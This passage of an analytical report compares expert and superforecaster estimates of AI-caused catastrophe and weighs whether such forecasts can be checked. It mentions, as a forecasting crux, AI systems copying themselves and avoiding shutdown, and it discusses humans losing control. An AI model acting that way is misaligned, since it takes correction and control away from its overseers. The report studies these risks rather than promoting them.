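which is nearly three times the probability she gives to rapid progress. Nobody can work backwards from her answer without knowing what she thinks of the other panellists. At least one superforecaster also admitted to having misread the question, so the 23% probably mixes answers to different questions.

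The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count a vote, so the institute can score predictions of it and reward the accurate ones. That is a sensible reason to ask the question, but a funder needs the probability that the scenario will come true, and titotal recommended asking for both the probability and the predicted vote. Because of the error, the committee cannot use the 23% to weight the 2026 medians for catastrophe, but the medians themselves are unaffected, because panellists gave them on the assumption that one scenario or the other had come true.

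Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The lack of an option for stagnation could have led panellists to give higher forecasts. Connacher Murphy, an author of the report, replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, and that some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. For software, later results support Murphy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with 80% success. Over nine months, the share of experts on the panel who thought AI would most likely matter as much as electricity in 2040 also rose, from 38% to 53%.

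### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Much higher figures come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The ratings were published only in aggregate, which helped the experts answer candidly but left them with no public record of accuracy to defend.

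For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. When experts assumed no new precautions against AI risks, they gave "catastrophic" an average of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The averages were highest for dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). When experts assumed "pragmatic" precautions, both averages fell to about 12%, and five risks stayed above 10%.

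A catastrophe in this study can be an event that kills no one. In MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, the top level of the scale starts at one million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and also includes the global collapse of democracy and a total surveillance state. The committee therefore cannot convert the 21.5% probability into expected deaths. The figure would be 215,000 over five years if every expert had in mind exactly one million deaths, and zero if they all had in mind only financial losses.

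Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the scale could move some risks above or below 10%. They also warn against combining the 18 risks into one high probability. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the experts were imagining much the same disaster under different headings, the combined chance could be little more than 21.5%, the figure for the highest single risk. A University of Queensland press release (2026) quotes the blunter claim that, unless something changes, there is "at least a 10 per cent chance" of such an outcome.

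Even with precautions, all 24 risks stayed above 5%. They include harm to the welfare of AI systems, although the scale had no entry for such harm and several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question. A reader of Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum summary of the study, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all causes and not only AI. If not, the reader suggested, AI may not have raised the risks at all, and experts may associate it with everything because people are building it into everything. The answer format could also have produced high ratings, because an expert with no opinion who divides the points equally among five levels puts 20% on catastrophe. Both explanations are conjectures, but they are reasons to doubt that a 5% rating reflects a specific belief about that risk.

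The LEAP results give another reason for caution. LEAP's experts put the chance that AI would kill 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2031 at no more than about one in four. The Delphi experts thought a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone was nearly as likely, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. The Delphi study's broader list of harms may explain part of this, and recruitment may explain some of the rest. The study accepted volunteers, who Saeri and colleagues acknowledge may be unusually worried about AI risk.

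### The tournament and the survey of researchers

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Participants read background material, including earlier estimates, and debated with one another before giving their final probabilities. The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly forecasting human extinction after it happened, so they rewarded participants partly for predicting what other forecasters would say.

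The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Members of the same group disagreed more widely than the two groups did. Apart from two outliers, the 29 AI experts' answers on extinction ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

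The following year, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked 1,321 of them how likely advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very large probabilities.

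This survey reached far more people than the others, but its question is the least useful for a burden table. The question has no end date, so nobody can turn the answer into an annual figure or ever score it as wrong. It also covers disempowerment, in which humans might lose control of their future without dying.

### Why the two sides disagree

In April and May 2023, the institute tried to find out why people who had studied AI risk disagreed so strongly. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about the risk. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent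 31.

The main question in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so deep that the population, or the world economy, would stay tiny for at least a million years. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate had little to do with even these small changes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

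Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both sides also thought powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant tasks, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

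The two groups approached these questions from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, and it was more willing to follow many-step arguments to their conclusions.

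The institute also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. A funder that waits for evidence from the next few years is therefore unlikely to learn which group is right about 2100.

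The two groups' forecasts were much closer on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and included a halved population or widespread misery as well as extinction. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Some sceptics considered even their own low forecasts alarming. One wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%.

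### How wording and recruitment change the answers

Wording had its largest effect in the public survey that accompanied the XPT. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the organisers asked for a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. For a population of 8.2 billion, the first answer implies 410 million expected deaths and the second about 550. Wording may affect experts less than the public, but their forecasts for 2030 fall in the same range of small probabilities, where people have little practice in telling 0.1% from 0.001%.

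Researchers' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Bouchard notes that in the AI Impacts survey, the median date for human-level AI moved by 69 years depending on whether the question referred to "tasks" or "occupations". Murphy answers that the two words can reasonably mean different things. Even so, few people would expect the dates to be that far apart.

The definition of an AI-caused death matters as well. In Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters considered the chance that AI would kill at least a million people. One of them gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrived, and a 20% chance if it did not. Together these come to

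0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%.

That forecaster counted wars fought with AI, while a colleague was unsure whether to include them. Another said they wavered between 0.2% and 20%, a hundredfold range.

Recruitment can matter as much as wording. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked the audience at Soares's Harvard book talk almost the same question that AI Impacts had used, but told them to assume that AI companies face little outside interference. Soares's book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed had given a median of 5%. The added assumption and the intervening progress in AI probably account for some of the difference, but the audience had also chosen to attend the talk and was not a random sample.

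Critics have made a similar complaint about the survey of researchers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objects that AI Impacts recruited from technical conferences and left out AI ethics conferences. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group assigned questions at random, and at least 95% of respondents answered the ones that mentioned extinction, so there is less support for the suspicion that only worried researchers answered them.

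Some surveys that appear to contradict these results did not ask for a probability. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers looked very different from headlines about human extinction. But a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. Surveys that seem to show more alarm call for the same caution. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop frontier AI development. Funders can use this as evidence of what researchers want, but it can't be entered in the table because it isn't a probability estimate.

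### Which results are comparable

| Exercise | Who answered | Event | Horizon | Result | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 2026 | Expert panel | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Slow: 0.08%, 1%, 2%. Rapid: 1%, 5%, 10% | XPT catastrophe |
| XPT catastrophe, 2022 | AI experts and superforecasters | Same as LEAP | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Experts: 0.35%, 5%, 12%. Superforecasters: 0.01%, 0.73%, 2.13% | LEAP |
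| XPT extinction, 2022 | Same as above | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% | Adversarial collaboration, roughly |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 concerned participants and 11 sceptics | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | Concerned 20%, sceptics 0.12% | XPT extinction, roughly |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Harvard audience, loosely |
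| Harvard audience, 2026 | 89 attendees | Same, with AI companies largely unimpeded | None | Median about 50% before, 70% after | AI Impacts survey, loosely |
| Delphi study, 2025 | 272 experts | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 | 18 of 24 risks at 10% or more | None |

Only LEAP and the XPT catastrophe question are suitable for a burden table, because both specify a number of deaths and a date. Their forecasts are also fairly consistent. The XPT's AI experts gave almost the same probabilities for 2050 and 2100 as LEAP's experts give when they assume rapid progress, and the XPT superforecasters' figures are close to LEAP's for slow progress. The comparison is imperfect because XPT participants did not have to assume any particular rate of progress and LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers. But it suggests that expectations about the pace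 of AI progress may explain part of the difference between the two XPT groups.

### From two scenarios to expected deaths

To compare LEAP's forecasts with annual deaths from disease, the committee can multiply each probability by 820 million and divide by the number of years between the survey and the end of the period. For 2030, that is about four and a half years:

- Slow progress: 0.0008 × 820,000,000 = 656,000 expected deaths, or about 146,000 a year.
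- Rapid progress: 0.01 × 820,000,000 = 8,200,000 expected deaths, or about 1.8 million a year.

WHO estimates that foodborne disease kills 1.52 million people a year. Based on forecasts from the same panel, AI catastrophe would rank above foodborne disease in the rapid scenario and far below it in the slow one. Both AI figures are minimums because they assume that a catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity. If it killed everyone, they would be ten times higher.

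A committee that is unsure which scenario to expect could weight them, leaving aside the moderate one. If it gave rapid progress a 10% chance and slow progress 90%, the probability of catastrophe by 2030 would be

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.08% = 0.172%,

or about 313,000 expected deaths a year. More than half of them come from the rapid scenario, even with its low weight. At equal weights, the total rises to about 984,000 a year. The row therefore depends on a second subjective probability, the chance of rapid progress, as well as on the risk of catastrophe in each scenario.

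The pace of AI progress would also change the figures for existing diseases. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, LEAP's experts forecast 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, a difference of 1.15 million a year. The same panel's median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 rises from 1% with slow progress to 5% with rapid progress, which adds an average of about 1.3 million expected deaths a year.

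These two effects are similar in size, but the catastrophe still belongs in the table alongside the lives saved from malaria. A research funder doesn't choose the pace of AI, only whether to pay for work that might lower the risk at whatever pace AI develops. The Delphi study comes closest to showing how much such work could help. Its experts thought that pragmatic precautions would cut the chance that dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe from 21.5% to about 12%, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask which precautions would achieve this or what they would cost.

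## Whether skill at forecasting unprecedented events can be checked

A committee with forecasts ranging from 0.12% to 20% would naturally ask which forecasters have been right before. Cooke's seed questions apply the same idea to experts on foodborne disease. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that it fails for human extinction caused by AI. Their argument has four premises:

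1. A probability deserves trust only if it comes from a reference class of similar past events, from a theory that yields the number, or from a forecaster with a proven record.
2. Extinction caused by AI has no close reference class.
3. No theory yields the number.
4. Skill on ordinary questions does not show skill on rare ones.

They conclude that the published probabilities are guesses and that governments should not base policy on them. They do not object to giving probabilities for unique events in general, and they accept that better evidence could one day support a forecast of AI catastrophe.

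### Reference classes and theories

Car insurers have a good reference class in past accidents among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that two reasonable choices of past data might give estimates about 20% apart, which is close enough to set a premium. The risk of a political event is harder to estimate. By 2015 no country had left the euro, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

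They accept that every reference class is imperfect and that the difference is one of degree. For AI the degree matters a lot. Someone who compares AI with electricity will give a low number, because no new technology has killed a tenth of humanity, while someone who compares it with the arrival of humans among less intelligent species will give a high one. The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration started from roughly these two positions. More data about electricity or extinct animals would not show which comparison fits, so the second premise holds at least for any figure precise enough to rank in a table.

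Scientists can estimate the frequency of some events that nobody has recorded, such as an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that impacts of a certain energy happen once a year and that each tenfold increase in energy makes them eight times rarer. An impact a million times as energetic is six tenfold increases away, so it should happen about once every 8⁶ years, or 262,000 years. Data from nuclear weapons tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. A sceptic can separately check the observations, the rate at which frequency falls with energy, and the size needed for a global disaster.

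AI also causes small accidents, but no known law connects their frequency with that of large ones. Small and large asteroids obey the same physics, whereas a chatbot that gives bad medical advice and a system that escapes human control would fail for different reasons, so counting failures of the first kind is little help in predicting the second. Existing theories cover at most part of the problem. Several works predict when AI will match humans by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far shakier than the asteroid model, and it does not address control at all.

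### What a record on ordinary questions shows

Without a reference class or a theory, a committee could still rely on a forecaster's record, but only if that record bears on the event being forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hypothetical forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe it, because skill at predicting elections has no obvious bearing on aliens.

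Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the idea of the superforecaster, concedes much of this. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that superforecasters earned their reputation in tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, on more than 400 questions over four years. Their average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than their competitors'. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 otherwise.

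The organisers chose questions whose answers they thought were between 10% and 90% likely, so a forecaster could do very well without having to distinguish 1% from 0.01%. The risk theorist Nassim Taleb had called the use of such tournaments for extreme risks a masquerade. Tetlock and colleagues replied that they expected the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, but that nobody knew how quickly because nobody had tested it. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) answered in *The Probability Conflation* that expert judgement fails to reflect extreme risks.

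Including rare events in the tournament would not solve the problem if the organisers averaged all the scores. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% on all the other questions, and gets an average Brier score of 0.125. Another knows only how often the rare events happen overall, but does moderately well on the other questions, and gets about 0.1. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, although a committee worried about rare disasters should prefer the first.

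### The two-forecaster thought experiment

Narayanan and Kapoor support their fourth premise by calculating how many questions two forecasters, F and G, would each have to answer before F had a 95% chance of a better score. The questions have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance gets 1%.

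They estimate the answer to be about a hundred million with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. After a forecast of 1%, the score is ln 0.01 = −4.6 if the event happens and ln 0.99 = −0.01 if it does not. Scores closer to zero are better.

Those figures depend on the assumption that F and G answer different questions. F might then lose just because F's questions were harder, and it takes a vast number of questions for that luck to average out. Narayanan and Kapoor give only orders of magnitude, and including the constants they drop would raise the log-score figure to about two billion.

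Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) provides formulas for the mean and variance of the difference between two forecasters' scores on one yes-or-no question, and these make the corrected calculation straightforward.

Call G's minimum *e*, here 0.01, and the true probability *p*. When *p* is above *e*, which is true of 99% of the questions, F and G give the same answer and the gap is zero. When *p* is below *e*, F does worse than G by ln(*e*/*p*) if the event happens, and better by about *e* − *p* if it does not. F's average gain at a given *p* is therefore about

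(*e* − *p*) − *p* × ln(*e*/*p*).

Averaged over all the questions, this comes to *e*²/2 − *e*²/4 = *e*²/4, or 0.000025 points per question. The variance of the gap is also about *e*²/4, so its standard deviation is *e*/2, or 0.005. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the average gain is 1.645 standard errors above zero, which requires

(1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000 questions.

| | Log score | Brier score |
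|---|---|---|
| F's average gain per question | *e*²/4 = 0.000025 | *e*³/3 = 0.00000033 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | *e*/2 = 0.005 | *e*²/√3 = 0.000058 |
| Questions needed if they answer the same ones | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's figure, for different ones | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |

These results are slightly too low because the formula assumes a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when so few events are expected. Among 108,000 questions, only about five events would happen despite a true probability below 1%. Using exact probabilities for the number of such events raises the log-score figure to nearly 140,000. The order of magnitude is still 100,000, which is a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's lower figure and a ten-millionth of their higher one.

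### What survives the correction

Even 100,000 questions are far more than any forecaster has answered. If the 400 questions in Tetlock's tournaments had been spread evenly between 0 and 1, about four would have had a true probability below 1%, and the expected number of those four events to occur would have been 0.02. In practice, the organisers avoided such questions altogether. No existing record could show whether a superforecaster exaggerates small risks, so the fourth premise holds for the records a committee could consult today.

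Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the exaggeration "empirically undetectable". Nearly all of the 140,000 questions are wasted because F and G agree on them. An organiser could ask only about events with a true probability below 1%. That would be laborious, but it would take only about 1,400 questions, and about seven of the events would happen.

The more two forecasters disagree, the fewer questions it takes to tell which of them is right. In another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, forecaster A gives AI extinction a 1% chance and forecaster B gives it one in a million. If the two disagreed in the same way about 300 comparable, independent events and A was right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one event happening. If B was right, the chance would be 0.03%. The gap in the adversarial collaboration was wider in percentage points, with a median of 20% among the concerned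 participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. Fourteen independent arrivals of powerful AI would probably be enough to tell which group was right. There will be only one, so any track record has to come from other events, and the committee again has to find a reference class. The argument therefore depends mostly on its second premise, and less on the statistics of rare events than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

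Their calculation also leaves out a danger in the opposite direction. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) shows that the effective sample size for comparing forecasts of extremes is the number of times the outcome lands beyond a forecast, however many forecasts there are. When such outcomes are scarce, a standard statistical test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster, whoever is right. Coelho checked this on risk models for seven stock indices over periods of 250 trading days. When the test significantly favoured the less cautious model, data from the remaining days contradicted the ranking in 18.4% of cases, compared with 6.9% when it favoured the more cautious one.

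On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster whose probabilities are far too low can also outscore an accurate one. Suppose 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening. There is a 37% probability that none of them happens, and in that case someone who said "one in a million" every time will outscore someone who gave the correct 1%. Several years without an AI catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that low forecasts were right.

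The choice of score matters too. Serafini and colleagues show that when the true chance is 0.1%, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast above 0.2%. The log score penalizes a forecast of zero infinitely if the event happens. Their 0.1% is close to the chance that seismologists calculated for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, in Italy, in the days before one struck. Seismologists can test such small probabilities because they divide a region into many small cells and forecast each one, but for AI catastrophe there is only one world to observe. The size of a disaster is even harder to check than its probability. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) proves that two forecasts can differ by any amount about the most extreme outcomes without the difference showing up in the usual scores.

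### How the 2022 tournament forecasts turned out

The XPT also included short-range questions, partly to find out whether accurate forecasters held different views about long-range risks. By 2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the 169 participants' forecasts with the results.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, but the average participant did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which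 did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but they were no more accurate than extending the trend.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

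| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants overestimated progress in carbon removal, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

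The most important result for the committee is that short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-range risk. If the best forecasters had mostly given low probabilities of catastrophe, or mostly high ones, the committee would have had a reason to prefer those numbers. Skill may still be relevant, because the institute could have missed a modest correlation. With 38 questions and participants so evenly matched, it could measure each person's skill only roughly.

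### Later forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters made the same error in other contests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a contest that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters underestimated scores on tests such as MATH. Superforecasters missed by the widest margin, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a similar ranking for the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the results most, experts came closer, and company leaders were somewhat too optimistic.

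The largest surprise came in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Those are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd, a LEAP panelist, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem on that level by the end of 2027. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move, after 88 hours of work in September 2026.

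That question had almost no reference class, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interviewer asked whether this made the question harder to forecast. The superforecaster said it had not felt harder, but that only people's accuracy would show whether it was.

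Experts came closer than superforecasters on the XPT's AI questions, which weakens one reason for preferring superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe to experts' higher ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if anyone's numbers deserve weight, it should be the superforecasters', because experts have done worse than trained forecasters in past research. The XPT results don't show that the forecasts of catastrophe are too low, since a person who misjudges when AI will win a medal can still be right about whether it will kill anyone.

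### Who becomes a forecaster

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high because of who makes them. People often go into AI research because they believe it can change the world, which makes it easy to believe that the change could be for the worse. They describe the AI safety community as an echo chamber in which a high estimate can signal commitment. Forecasting as a hobby also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement where many people worry about AI. A bias among election forecasters would become obvious after a few elections, but forecasts of extinction have no series of outcomes to check them against.

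Selection can also work the other way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The survey does not show whether they were less concerned because they had not heard the arguments, or whether people who were already worried were more likely to study them. Superforecasters are also a selected group, chosen for their accuracy on questions about world politics, where expecting little to change is often a good strategy.

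A survey of 421 forecasters offers a partial test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every human task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. If worry had made them exaggerate what AI can do, their forecasts for 2025 should have been too high. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risks from its models to "high", which it did.

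The group overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when the result was about 0.6%, but it shows little sign of exaggeration on AI itself. However, its record doesn't show whether it is right about the step from powerful AI to mass death, where worried people and sceptics disagree most.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the scoring rule may also push estimates upward, because the log score heavily penalizes forecasters who dismiss an event that then happens. If a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the best answer under the log score is the average, 0.505%, which is about half the higher figure but about 50 times the lower one. Narayanan and Kapoor think the median may better reflect what people mean by their true belief. For a burden table, though, the average is the right number. For an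 event that kills 820 million people, the two possibilities imply 82,000 and 8.2 million expected deaths, and both the mean of those figures and a 0.505% chance give 4.1 million.

### Refusing to give a number

Tetlock and colleagues reply to critics that decisions depend on probabilities even when nobody states them. Governments cannot prepare for every disaster that somebody can describe, so they have to choose based on some view of what is likely. Without a way to compare likelihoods, anyone with a frightening enough story could block a technology, as opponents tried to do with the Large Hadron Collider. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefers had raised their estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether he would have been more likely to act if the briefers had a proven forecasting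 record.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay shows how hard it is to avoid such judgements. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her 15% estimate of AI doom optimistic, they objected that it was about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic. By their standard, an optimist would say about 0.015%. If doom means the death of all 8.2 billion people, that is still 1.2 million expected deaths. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This claim compares two probabilities that they say nobody can estimate reliably.

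Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of proof is unequal, because people who want the state to restrict others' freedom must justify it to the public, and their essay is about such restrictions. That answer is weaker against a research grant, which takes money from other research but doesn't stop anyone from building anything.

The unreliability they describe applies equally to low estimates. If no reference class, theory or record supports an estimate of 5%, none supports 0.01% or "practically zero" either. A committee that accepts their argument should therefore conclude that it does not know where AI catastrophe belongs in the table, rather than place it at the bottom.

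### Scoring events that come earlier

Stating a probability also makes a forecaster accountable. Nobody can score a claim that a risk is "negligible", but a forecaster who says 0.1% this year and 3% next year has to explain the change. Forecasters can also give probabilities for earlier events that would be more or less likely if their view of catastrophe were right.

Suppose a sceptic gives a 2% chance that an AI-assisted attack will kill at least 1,000 people by 2030, and a worried expert gives 30%. If the committee initially trusts them equally and the attack happens, it should then place 94% of its trust in the expert, because 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02) = 0.94. If the attack does not happen, the sceptic's share rises to only 58%. Either result would leave part of the disagreement untested, since either forecaster could be right about attacks on that scale and wrong about whether an attack could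 kill a tenth of humanity. The adversarial collaboration found the same limit when it looked for questions that would settle the dispute by 2030.

Narayanan and Kapoor support this kind of forecasting and accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well will probably do so again, provided that the question is clear and measures something important in the real world. Narayanan is also a co-author of the first LEAP report. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, with a running record of each type of forecaster's accuracy. LEAP already includes questions on losses from cybercrime and on whether a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the organisers want to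 identify the most accurate panellists and see what they believe about other topics. This approach found no useful pattern in the XPT, but LEAP should eventually have many more answers about AI.

When no outcome is available, a committee can still check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) calls consistency a "silver standard" for use when the truth is unknown. Someone who gives a higher probability of catastrophe by 2030 than by 2050 has made a mistake, whatever the true figures are. Such checks can expose careless forecasters, but consistent answers may still be far from the truth.

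Of the two quantities combined in the AI row, only the chance of rapid progress by 2030 can be checked against forecasters' records. It is a forecast about milestones, and most forecasters have expected those later than they arrived. If that persuaded the committee to raise its weight on LEAP's rapid scenario from 10% to 50%, the expected deaths would roughly triple. The other quantity is the 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if progress is rapid, and no forecaster's record yet shows whether that 1% should be 10% or 0.01%.

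## Evidence hierarchies and the rank of expert forecasts

Medicine has long had to decide how far to trust experts when no track record can settle the question. Doctors who relied on their own experience could easily go wrong, because some patients recover without treatment and some cases are easier to remember than others. In *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman (2019) prefer research because systematic methods reduce the risk of being misled by bias or chance, and because a published method lets outsiders judge how good the evidence is.

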